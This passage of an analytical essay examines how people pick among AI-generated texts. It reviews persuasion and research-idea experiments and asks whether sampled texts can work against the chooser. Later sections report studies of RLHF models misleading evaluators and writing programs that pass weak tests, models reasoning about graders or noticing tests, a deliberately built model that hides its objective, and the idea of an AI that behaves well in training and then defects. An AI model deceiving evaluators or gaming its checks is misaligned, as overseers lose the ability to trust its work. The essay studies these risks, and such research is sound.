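Selection pressure still grows logarithmically with the number of texts when a person chooses, because this growth follows from counting ranks, whoever assigns them. If the person's impressions are noisy, the formula gives an upper limit on that pressure. Returns also diminish, unless quality is heavy-tailed. In the bell-curve model, where picks never get worse, reading a hundred explanations with the same care as ten increases the pick's advantage over an average sample by only about 60%.

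The position of the peak doesn't carry over to a human chooser, because it depends on coefficients that nobody can infer for a person from the reward-model data. Nor can we use the formula to tell whether a person's curve has a peak at all, since a curve of this shape always has one if β is positive. Even reward models don't always produce this shape. When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxies, the gold score followed a different formula, d(α − β ln d).

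The experiments suggest that a decline is not inevitable at the batch sizes people can manage. Results with the maths verifier kept improving up to 400 samples, and selection clearly helped at 64 samples in WebGPT. But a decline can occur within 256 samples, as it did with the weak reward model that Aminian and colleagues tested, and someone judging texts on an unfamiliar subject may be closer to that model than to a good one.

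### Measuring the curve for one reader

The researcher could measure her own curve, with herself as the proxy, by extending the test suggested earlier for her largest errors, in which she ranks explanations of something chemists already understand before checking the answers. From one ranking of forty, she can estimate how often she would pick a correct explanation for any n up to forty. OpenAI describes the method, which considers every possible batch of n texts from the forty. If N is the total number of texts, the one ranked i-th from the bottom is the best in a batch of n with probability

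(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n)

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to select b items from a. For n = 10 and N = 40, her favorite wins 25% of the batches, her second choice 19% and her third 15%. Adding up these percentages for the correct explanations gives her estimated success rate with ten samples. She would need to repeat this for many phenomena and average the results, since the curve for a single prompt can be as erratic as the one for the riddle.

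The calculation assumes that she would rank ten explanations the same way if she read only those ten, so it can't detect the effect of tiredness. To detect it, she would have to read small and large batches on separate occasions and compare her picks. A ranking of forty explanations also can't show whether her picks would begin to get worse at 150.

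## What have experiments with human choosers found?

People who pick among model-written texts seem to do slightly better than chance, though the best experiment on this can't quite rule out that they do no better. People can also badly misjudge what a text will achieve, as researchers found when they carried out ideas that reviewers had rated highly. No published experiment seems to have varied the number of model-written texts a person picks from and separately measured how well the chosen text met the goal, so nobody knows how results change as people choose from more texts.

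### Picking the most persuasive of five messages

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, came closest to testing best-of-n with human choosers. GPT-3 wrote fifty messages of about 200 words in favor of a ban on smoking in public places. Each of 300 people read five of these messages, drawn at random, and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade a future reader. Bai and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-3.5 and a ban on assault weapons. The proxy was the choosers' guess at how persuasive each message was, and the goal was to actually change the minds of other people, who rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message.

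The table shows how many more points support rose among these readers than among people who read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

| Message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Random model message | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Model message picked from five | 5.04 | 2.35 |
| Message written by a person | 3.36 | 2.35 |

Over both studies, a picked message moved readers by 0.94 points more than a random one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88. If real, this gain means that picking made the messages about a third more effective, but the studies were too small to show whether the gain is real. About 300 people read each kind of message in the first study and about 500 in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.94 points, Bai and colleagues would have needed roughly 3,300 readers of picked and random messages in total, about twice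 as many as they had. Taken separately, the two studies favor the hypothesis that picking made no difference by about 8 to 1 and 23 to 1, although these ratios depend on how large a gain one expects beforehand.

A small gain could mean that the choosers judged badly or that the messages differed little. Someone who picks the best of five without error gets a text 1.16 standard deviations better than average, but that is only a few points if all fifty messages are about equally persuasive. Both models were tuned, which probably made their messages more alike than a base model's would have been.

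The choosers may also have favoured the wrong arguments, because what appeals to a supporter of the ban may not persuade a sceptic. Bai and colleagues admitted only people whose support for the ban was at least 60 out of 100, and these people had to guess what would move readers who agreed with them less.

### Removing failures and picking favorites

Choosers can do well when they only need to recognize a failure. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 davinci, a base model, to write three articles on each of six topics that real propaganda campaigns had covered. They surveyed 8,221 US adults. Among those who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim the propaganda promoted. Agreement was 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda.

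A human curator then read the 18 articles and removed two that didn't make the intended claim. Agreement among readers of the other 16 was 45.6%. Keeping 16 texts out of 18 applies only 0.12 nats of selection pressure, yet it raised agreement by 2.1 percentage points. The curator was checking for a definite property that any careful reader could see, so reader noise and reader bias could have little effect on the choice.

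Goldstein and colleagues also report a much larger gain. They edited the prompts, which raised average agreement to 46.4%, and estimated that a propagandist who also selected the best of three articles on each topic would reach 52.7%. But they picked the best articles from the survey results rather than having a reader choose them, so the figure applies to a chooser who already knows those results.

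The optimizer's curse inflates even that figure. If the survey divided its readers evenly among the versions of each article, about 390 people read each version, and each version's agreement rate had a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If three articles were equally persuasive, the highest rate would be about 2 points too high on average. A person choosing without the survey results would probably have achieved an agreement rate between 46.4% and 52.7%, but the experiment doesn't show where in that range.

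The chooser's taste matters more for poems. Köbis and Mossink (2021), summarized in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), ran two experiments, with 830 participants in total, on reactions to poems by GPT-2, an earlier base model. They compared poems that people had selected from the model's output with poems taken at random. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) reports that readers found it hard to identify the selected poems as machine-written. But *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that selection made only a small difference to how highly readers rated the poems and how often they recognized them as machine-written. Here one person's impression was the proxy and other people's impressions were the goal. If tastes in poetry differ widely, even a chooser who knows exactly what she likes will do little to improve other people's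 impressions.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Unlike a persuasive message, which only has to work on its readers, a research idea has to work when someone carries it out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tuned model from Anthropic, to write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. One set of 49 ideas came from a model's ranking, and Si, the first author, picked a second set of 49 by hand. Only 17 ideas were in both sets. For comparison, 49 human experts each wrote one idea.

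Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, Si's picks averaged 5.32 overall, the model's picks 4.83 and the experts' ideas 4.69. Si's picks also scored higher than the model's for novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Their overall lead of 0.49 points over the model's picks is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

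If Si considered every distinct idea, choosing 49 out of about 1,400 applied a little over 3 nats of selection pressure, far more than picking one message out of five. The study compares a human chooser with a model chooser, but no one reviewed a random sample of the model's ideas, so we can't tell how much better either chooser did than random selection.

The reviewers' scores were also impressions, and not very reliable. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups, took the ideas that one group scored in the top and bottom quarters, and checked whether the other group agreed. It agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of papers at a machine-learning conference in 2021 agreed 66% of the time. In the bell-curve model, 56.1% implies a correlation of only about 0.12 between the two groups' scores. About seven eighths of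 an idea's apparent lead in one group's scores would then be error.

To reduce this guesswork, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas, spending an average of 103 hours each. Each researcher received a randomly chosen idea from a topic they preferred. The model wrote 24 of the ideas and experts wrote 19. Another 58 researchers reviewed the resulting papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

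| Score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' at first and lower at the end, although the differences in the final scores could be due to chance.

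Part of the drop may be due to lucky first scores. The 24 model ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, whereas the full sets from the earlier study averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 expert ideas had scored somewhat below the experts' average. Even if both differences were entirely due to error in the first scores, they would explain at most about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two drops.

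### Was the drop caused by selection?

The model's ideas came from the top of a large pool, while each expert wrote only one. The optimizer's curse could explain why the reviewers' scores turned out too high, but only through errors the reviewers shared with the chooser, because they had not picked the ideas themselves. The same limit applies to any second reader.

Selection could have caused the drop if the chooser liked the same misleading features as the reviewers did. Alternatively, all of the model's ideas may look better on paper than they are, in which case the reviewers would have overrated a random one just as much. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to carry out a random sample of the model's ideas as well. Si and colleagues report the 24 model ideas as one group, so their results don't show how a human chooser's picks fared after execution.

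The reviews suggest which features misled people. In the earlier study, reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with their excitement scores but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that a proposed method would work, though one warned that the outcome was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After execution, reviewers looked at the results and also noticed problems that hardly anyone had mentioned before, such as weak comparisons and high computing costs.

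Some of the model's ideas included work that no one could carry out as described. One reviewer praised a plan to have native speakers judge a model's answers, but the researcher who carried out the project used automatic scoring instead. Six of the model's ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, though leaving them out did not change the conclusion. Another idea proposed a test on ethical dilemmas from a dataset that doesn't exist. A language model can easily write impressive details like these, and a reader who is impressed by them will tend to pick texts that contain them.

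The scores given before execution showed little sign of predicting which ideas would score best afterward. Among the model's ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement. Among the experts' ideas, the overall correlation was 0.16. These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas. The true overall correlation for the model's ideas could plausibly lie between −0.5 and 0.3.

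A low correlation among the model's ideas is also less surprising because they had already survived a strict selection. As in the bell-curve model, first impressions are much less useful for telling finalists apart than for sorting a whole batch. So the result gives people some reason not to put much trust in the order of the finalists, but it is poor evidence that first impressions can't separate good ideas from bad ones in a raw batch. A researcher with one month of laboratory time might do better to run quick tests of her five favorite explanations than to spend the whole month on the one she likes best.

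### Judging messages in advance

People's ratings of persuasiveness are often good enough to identify a message that works, but not one that works better than an ordinary alternative. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants rated many short messages in two preliminary tests. Several seemed significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then showed four messages to new participants and measured their intention to follow public health advice, which was closer to the study's goal than rated persuasiveness.

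All four messages worked better than no message, but over three studies none of them consistently did better than a standard public health message. One message, which appealed to reciprocity, seemed to work in an earlier study but had no significant effect when the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later. They suggest that the first result may have been a false positive, or that people's views of the pandemic had settled by then. If they chose this message for its strong first result, the optimizer's curse would also lead to a weaker result in the repeat study.

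Forecasts can be too high even when nobody selects among the options. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages about masks on Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. This was general optimism, since they made a forecast for every message. The optimizer's curse would add to this overestimate for anyone who used only the message with the highest forecast.

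### Preference for agreeable and confident answers

Random errors make a reader's judgement less reliable, but a shared liking for the wrong features leads many readers to the same bad texts. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one, as did reward models trained on human preferences. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that readers underestimated factual errors more in assertive answers than in hesitant ones.

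Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found a similar preference in experiments with 1,604 people. Participants rated flattering answers higher in quality, although these answers made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people. An answer can therefore seem better to someone who wants good advice while being worse advice.

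None of these experiments varied how many texts people could choose from, but a larger batch gives such a preference more chances to determine the choice. Suppose that the researcher has a favorite theory about her catalyst, and that one in twenty sampled explanations supports it. A batch of four contains a supporting explanation 19% of the time, and a batch of forty 87% of the time. If she always picks a supporting explanation when there is one, she will pick one at those same rates. Whether this harms her depends on whether the theory is right. A chooser could guard against such a preference by writing down her own view beforehand and asking someone with a different view to read the same batch.

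*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which nearly 77,000 people had political conversations with language models. In some conditions, a reward model selected the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Training and selection for persuasion made the models more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make their claims less accurate.

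Hackenburg and colleagues also tested other methods, including different prompts, so the overall loss of accuracy doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. But it shows that texts can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate. Someone who keeps the explanation that convinces her most is also selecting for persuasiveness. Unlike the reward model, she can reject claims she knows to be false, but this helps her only with claims she can check.

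### Experiments with more options

Brainstorming rests on the assumption that "quantity breeds quality". *The Role of Abstraction*, a study of how adolescents select ideas, points out that more ideas are useful only if people then recognize the good ones. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) compared people who brainstormed alone with people in groups. Those who worked alone produced more ideas, and more original ones, but the ideas they selected were no better than those the groups selected. In both conditions, the selected ideas were on average no better than the full set. In 2010, the same researchers found that people tend to select feasible and desirable ideas at the expense of original ones.

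In this comparison of people working alone with people talking to each other, having more options didn't lead to a better pick. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Participants also chose among ideas they had just produced, which may be harder to judge than a stranger's.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, varied the number of ideas more directly. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. 95 worked without help, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and usefulness, which included how suitable the story was for its audience and how likely a publisher was to develop it into a book. Compared with stories by the unaided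 writers, stories by writers with access to one idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness. With access to five ideas, the increases were 8.1% and 9.0%.

Access to more ideas led to stories that other readers rated higher. But the writers produced their own stories, and could combine several ideas or use one as a starting point, rather than simply picking a text. Those allowed to request up to five ideas requested 2.55 on average, and only a quarter requested all five.

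The benefit went mainly to people who had scored low on a test of creativity. Access to five ideas raised the usefulness of their stories by 11.5%, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. This would make sense if the ideas mostly helped people who had few of their own. Writers did not rate their own stories more highly when they had access to ideas.

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021) tested 156 people who wrote emails with zero, one, three or six suggestions from GPT-2 at once. More suggestions helped them find things to write but made them less efficient. In *Choice Over Control* (2023), people took an average of 306 seconds to finish a short writing task with three suggestions, compared with 281 seconds with none. They also wrote longer texts when they could choose among several suggestions. Longer texts and longer writing times aren't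 evidence of better writing, so these results are more informative about the effort of choosing than about its benefit.

### The missing experiment

The table compares the studies in which people selected texts or drew on several of them.

| Study | Basis of the choice | Later measure | Number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | A supporter's guess at what persuades | Change in other readers' support | 5 |
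| Goldstein and colleagues | Whether the article makes the intended claim | Readers' agreement with the claim | 18, of which the curator kept 16 |
| Si and colleagues, 2024 | One researcher's judgement of ideas | Other researchers' scores | About 200 distinct ideas per topic |
| Doshi and Hauser | Writers' use of story ideas | Other readers' ratings | 0, 1 or up to 5 |
| *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* | Writers' use of suggestions | Writing behavior | 0, 1, 3 or 6 |

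To measure the curve for human choosers, an experiment would have to assign people at random to batches of different sizes, have each person pick one finished text, and measure the goal in a way that doesn't depend on their impressions. Measuring the goal once for every text in a pool and drawing all the batches from that pool would take the least work. For example, a base model could write several hundred explanations for each of many phenomena that chemists already understand. Experts who know the answers would grade the explanations, and chemists who don't know them would choose from batches of 4, 10, 40 and 100. The average grade of the whole pool would give the expected result of a random pick, so that baseline would need no further testing.

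The choosers should also rate their pick, to show whether their ratings rise faster than the pick's actual quality as the number of texts grows. Half of the choosers should have a fixed time for each text and the other half a fixed time for the whole batch, to separate the effect of hurried reading from the effect of having more texts to choose from.

The explanations in each batch must all answer the same question, because a reader who can tell answers to an easy question from answers to a hard one may still be unable to rank forty answers to a single question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) illustrates why this matters using four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge who gives all four the top score has to choose at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. The order of the texts should also be random, since position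 may affect what people pick. *Deepening ideas vs. exploring new ones*, an analysis of 5,848 ideas from brainstorming sessions with 148 participants, listed visual placement as a possible influence on people's selections.

The main obstacle is the amount of reading. In the earlier example where one explanation in five is right, the chance of picking a right one fell from 31% with ten samples to 24% with forty. The experiment would need about 630 choices at each batch size to detect that drop with 80% probability. At two minutes per text, the choices from forty would take 840 hours of reading. The drop to 18% with a hundred samples is larger, so about 170 choices at each size would be enough, but those from a hundred would still take nearly 570 hours.

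An experiment on persuasion would demand less of the choosers but need more readers. Judging by the precision of Bai and colleagues' results, measuring the effect of one message with a standard error of one point would take up to 130 readers. All fifty messages on one topic would therefore need about 6,500 readers, twice as many as took part in their two studies combined. After that, any number of people could choose from two, five, twenty or all fifty messages, and the experimenters would already know how persuasive each pick was.

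## Can the sampled texts work against the person who picks?

Sampled texts can work against the person who picks, but only if an agent with other goals helped produce them. A plain base model is probably not such an agent, though it can imitate one. Training on human approval may unintentionally make wrong answers more convincing, but the best-known experiment on this has serious flaws. Some capable models now reason about how graders will score them, an ability that an adversary would need but that doesn't by itself make a model an adversary.

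### What makes an error adversarial

Suppose a company sells the coating on the researcher's catalyst and wants her to credit the coating for the improvement. In a model by Manheim and Garrabrant, an agent like this company knows how she will choose and sorts the options before she sees them. It multiplies how well each option serves the agent by how much she overrates it, and favors options with a high product. The product is high for explanations that credit the coating and that she overrates, but also for explanations that blame the coating and that she underrates, because both numbers are then negative. If her errors average zero, the two kinds balance out, and the sorting alone gains the company nothing. But she then discards the explanations that don't impress her, including the underrated ones, and most of what remains credits the coating.

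Garrabrant's original essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives the simpler example of aspiring basketball players who lie about their height. It also points out that an adversary can more easily manipulate a few options with extreme proxy values than all of them. When a person picks the best of forty texts, the adversary needs to manipulate only one text per batch.

In another version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, the agent has no stake in the measure until someone offers a reward for it. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. Training a language model on human approval is closer to the cobra story than to the coating company. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial effects, so their curves can't show whether such effects occur.

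### A plain base model

A base model is trained to predict the next token accurately, whether or not a reader would later pick the text. Kees and janus argue in *Cyborgism* that such a model will therefore never make a less accurate prediction to steer a text somewhere. Some of its samples will still impress the researcher for bad reasons, but the flaws in those samples don't serve any aim of the model. If too many of the forty explanations credit the coating, the most likely reason is that similar claims were common in the training text.

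This argument rests on how developers train base models, and Kees and janus offer no measurements to support it. It applies only to models without further training. They suggest fine-tuning models on data from people who work with the models, and the argument would not cover a model tuned that way.

### A base model that imitates a manipulative author

A base model can imitate people who write to win readers over. If the researcher pastes two paragraphs of the coating company's brochure into her prompt, the most accurate continuation may be more of the brochure. The company wrote the brochure to impress chemists and sell coatings, so a good imitation will push her toward the company's coatings, even though nobody there knows of her.

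In this example, a real agent with other goals acts indirectly. If the model instead drifts into the voice of an invented swindler, nobody gains from her mistake, so the definition of adversarial Goodhart fits badly. The text may be just as misleading, but the swindler can't adapt to her. If she starts to distrust exact figures and doesn't mention this in the prompt, the next samples will contain as many exact figures as before. The model also writes each sample separately, so it can't coordinate them. But all forty samples share a prompt, so a misleading brochure in the prompt can affect them all.

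### A model tuned on human approval

Tuning a model on human approval makes it produce more of the kind of answer people prefer, so the researcher chooses among texts that earlier raters have shaped. If she shares a bias with those raters, the samples will already appeal to it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to detect. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators saw answers from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the passage questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained for the task and one trained on general preferences. For the programming task, the model earned its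 reward by writing programs that passed two simple tests.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

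The evaluators approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. Each question about a passage had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

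*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that it had cut the passages short during training. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on whether they sounded good.

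Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, with full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall while its reward rose. They repeated only this setting, not the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found milder cuts in about a third of the prompts.

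*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly cuts texts short. They add that real evaluators don't have time to check long passages either, so a reward model that isn't given the passage is realistic. They still consider the deception unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

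The critique seriously weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary training, but the conditions it describes are close to the researcher's. Nobody knows why her catalyst improves in damp air, so a model can't have learned the answer and raters couldn't have checked it. On such questions, raters can reward only what sounds right. It would be more reassuring if training on questions with known answers taught models to be careful on open ones too, but neither experiment tested this.

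### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages at a time, and a simulated audience of twenty characters, all played by another language model, chose between them. In the simpler of their two training methods, they used best-of-two selection and trained each model on the message that most of the audience preferred.

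The trained models won more often against their untrained versions, but in nine of ten comparisons their messages also became more harmful, despite instructions to stay truthful. The increases are large in relative terms, but most start from low rates. Disinformation appeared in 1.66% of one model's social media posts before training and 4.79% after, a rise of 189%. Misleading sales pitches from the same model rose from 0.91% to at most 1.43%. The same training reduced disinformation in the other model's social media posts from 7.78% to 5.53%.

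The summary of El and Zou's paper reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but according to the paper's tables, those figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain raised deception by only 5.7%. El and Zou also tested one result on people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. In that case, the trained model's pitches appealed to human readers as well as simulated ones, but the experiment doesn't show that false claims were the cause.

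In the studies by Wen and colleagues and by El and Zou, selection for approval was enough to change the texts, as in the cobra story, and no intent to deceive was needed. If the researcher picks from texts by a model trained this way, part of the pressure on her judgement comes from the training, even when n is small.

### A capable model that represents how it is being judged

A model could also work out what its judge will look for and write to suit. Developers have begun to report signs that models try to work this out. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic said the most concerning trend during training was that the model increasingly speculated about graders in its written reasoning. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic also found the model more likely than recent predecessors to mention that it might be in a test. One automated test gave the opposite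 result, but Anthropic believed that result was wrong. Anthropic still rated the overall alignment risk as very low.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic probably underestimates how often the model notices that it is being tested, because monitoring its written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. Many of the evaluators were models from the same family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The critique doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties.

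A model that reasons about its grader may just be trying to do the task well, as a student who asks what the examiner wants may be trying to answer the question. For adversarial Goodhart, the model would also need a goal that conflicts with the researcher's. Developers can deliberately train a model to have both. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. They built it to test methods of detecting hidden objectives, so it shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one.

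Models can persuade people when someone gives them that goal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, compared several leading models with human persuaders in text conversations about policy. The models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models' advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared.

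People in these conversations could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with the impression that the other side had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. These people had one conversation at a time and didn't compare forty versions of a text, but the result still suggests that the researcher shouldn't expect a false explanation to feel false. It may also help to compare samples of similar length, so that a text isn't picked just because it makes more claims.

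### How choosing amplifies a rare deceptive text

A model that deceives rarely can still deceive a chooser often. Suppose a share q of its samples are deceptive, and a deceptive text always beats an honest one. The chooser then picks a deceptive text whenever the batch contains at least one. An honest sample has probability 1 − q, so a batch of n honest samples has probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and

chance of picking a deceptive text = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

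| Share of deceptive samples (q) | n = 10 | n = 40 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

As long as a batch of n texts is unlikely to contain a deceptive one, picking from the batch multiplies the risk by almost n. Tests on single samples can therefore be misleading. If 1.7% of samples are deceptive, the researcher picks a deceptive one from about half of her batches of forty, but someone who checks the model by reading twenty single samples has a 71% chance of seeing none. If 0.1% are deceptive, a tester would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of drawing at least one, and would still have to recognize it.

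The result depends heavily on assuming that a deceptive text always wins. Suppose instead that it only seems as good as an honest text at the 99th percentile. With q = 0.1%, the researcher picks a deceptive text 0.9% of the time from ten samples, 3.5% from a hundred and almost never from a thousand, because a batch that large nearly always contains an honest text that impresses her more. A large enough batch therefore protects her against moderately convincing deception, though it still makes her more likely to pick a deceptive text if such texts seem better than any honest one.

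### Why intent matters when the sum is the same

The first formula also applies to the earlier example, where one text in a thousand fools the reader by accident. That case isn't adversarial, because nobody shaped the text to exploit her errors. The chance of a bad pick is the same with or without intent, but the remedies differ.

A colleague is good protection against texts that fool the researcher by chance. If each of these has a one in ten chance of fooling the colleague too, the colleague will catch about nine in ten of them. But a text written to fool chemists will probably fool both of them. Rereading on another day has the same limitation.

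The researcher also can't rely as much on practice with solved problems to estimate how often she is fooled, because an adversary could be honest wherever she is likely to check and deceive her only about the catalyst. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes the extreme version, in which an AI system does what people want during training and stops once it has enough power.

Picking at random from the top-rated share of samples helps the person only while deceptive texts are rarer than that share. If 1% of samples deceive her completely and she picks from the top 10%, about one pick in ten will be deceptive. If 10% of samples deceive her completely, nearly all her picks will be deceptive. An agent that knows her method could produce more deceptive texts, whereas accidental errors don't become more common in response to it.

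### Are base models safer to choose from?

The case for base models is that their errors don't serve anyone's interests and that no earlier selection has made those errors more appealing. Kees and janus also argue that tuning forces people to see everything through the tuned model's preferences, which are hard to detect.

One reply is that a tuned model may be right more often, which can outweigh the greater appeal of its mistakes. Suppose the researcher only accepts or rejects explanations, like the verifier in the earlier example. With p again the share of right samples, and τ and f her chances of accepting a right and a wrong one,

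odds that an accepted explanation is right = [p / (1 − p)] · (τ / f)

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, f rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. If τ stays the same, tuning still helps her as long as it raises the odds of a right answer by a larger factor. When Chandna and colleagues trained with full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, which raises the odds by a factor of 2.7 and would more than offset the increase in f that Wen and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because it combines two experiments, and both began the approval training with a model that had already learned from example answers, not a plain base model.

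A base model also doesn't protect the researcher from imitated manipulation or accidental flukes. Its varied samples help her find good explanations but also include more kinds of strange ones. Most of the samples are poor, so she has to read more of them, which makes it more likely that the batch contains a rare text that fools her.

So base models are not safer in general. In a well-understood field, a tuned model's higher accuracy probably matters more. For the catalyst, where training on approval may have added confidence but no knowledge, the argument for a base model is stronger. No experiment seems to have compared the two by letting people pick from batches of each and then checking the picks.

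### Checks that don't depend on impressions

An experiment protects the researcher against every kind of deception in a text, because a text can't change how the catalyst behaves. The best experiment is one where her favorite explanation and its rivals predict different results. If the model proposed the experiment, she should check that a wrong explanation could fail it.

She can also look up individual claims. If 10% of the claims in an explanation are false, checking ten at random finds at least one false claim about 65% of the time. But if the whole argument depends on a single false claim among 37, ten random checks will find it only 27% of the time. She should start with the claims that the conclusion depends on.

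The check should also differ from whatever the model learned to satisfy. Wen and colleagues' training selected partly for passing simple tests, and the trained model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators devised. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from the model before training failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

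*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the measure secret, but says this probably wouldn't work against a superintelligent adversary. The researcher has to tell the model what she wants, but not how she will check the result. Reading the model's internal activity isn't yet a reliable alternative. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in that activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing on their own model.

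She also needs to know which model wrote the samples, how it was trained, any hidden instructions from the company that runs it, and every document in the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever controls a persuasive model can decide which positions it will argue for. The researcher can test for some of these influences by running her prompt again without the brochure, or with a model from another developer. If 30% of the samples credit the coating when the brochure is in the prompt and only 5% do when it is left out, the brochure is responsible for most of that support. She can count these samples without judging which explanations are convincing.

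## What changes when each choice shapes the next samples?

A person who builds a text paragraph by paragraph, choosing among a few samples each time, can apply far more selection pressure than by picking once. Fifty choices among four paragraphs can add up to nearly 32 nats, whereas picking the best of 200 separate samples gives at most 4.3. But she judges each paragraph before the rest exists, so much of this pressure may favor whatever impresses her in that paragraph alone. Her choices can also influence later samples if she prompts for features of earlier winners, or if a developer trains a model on those winners.

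### Adding up successive picks

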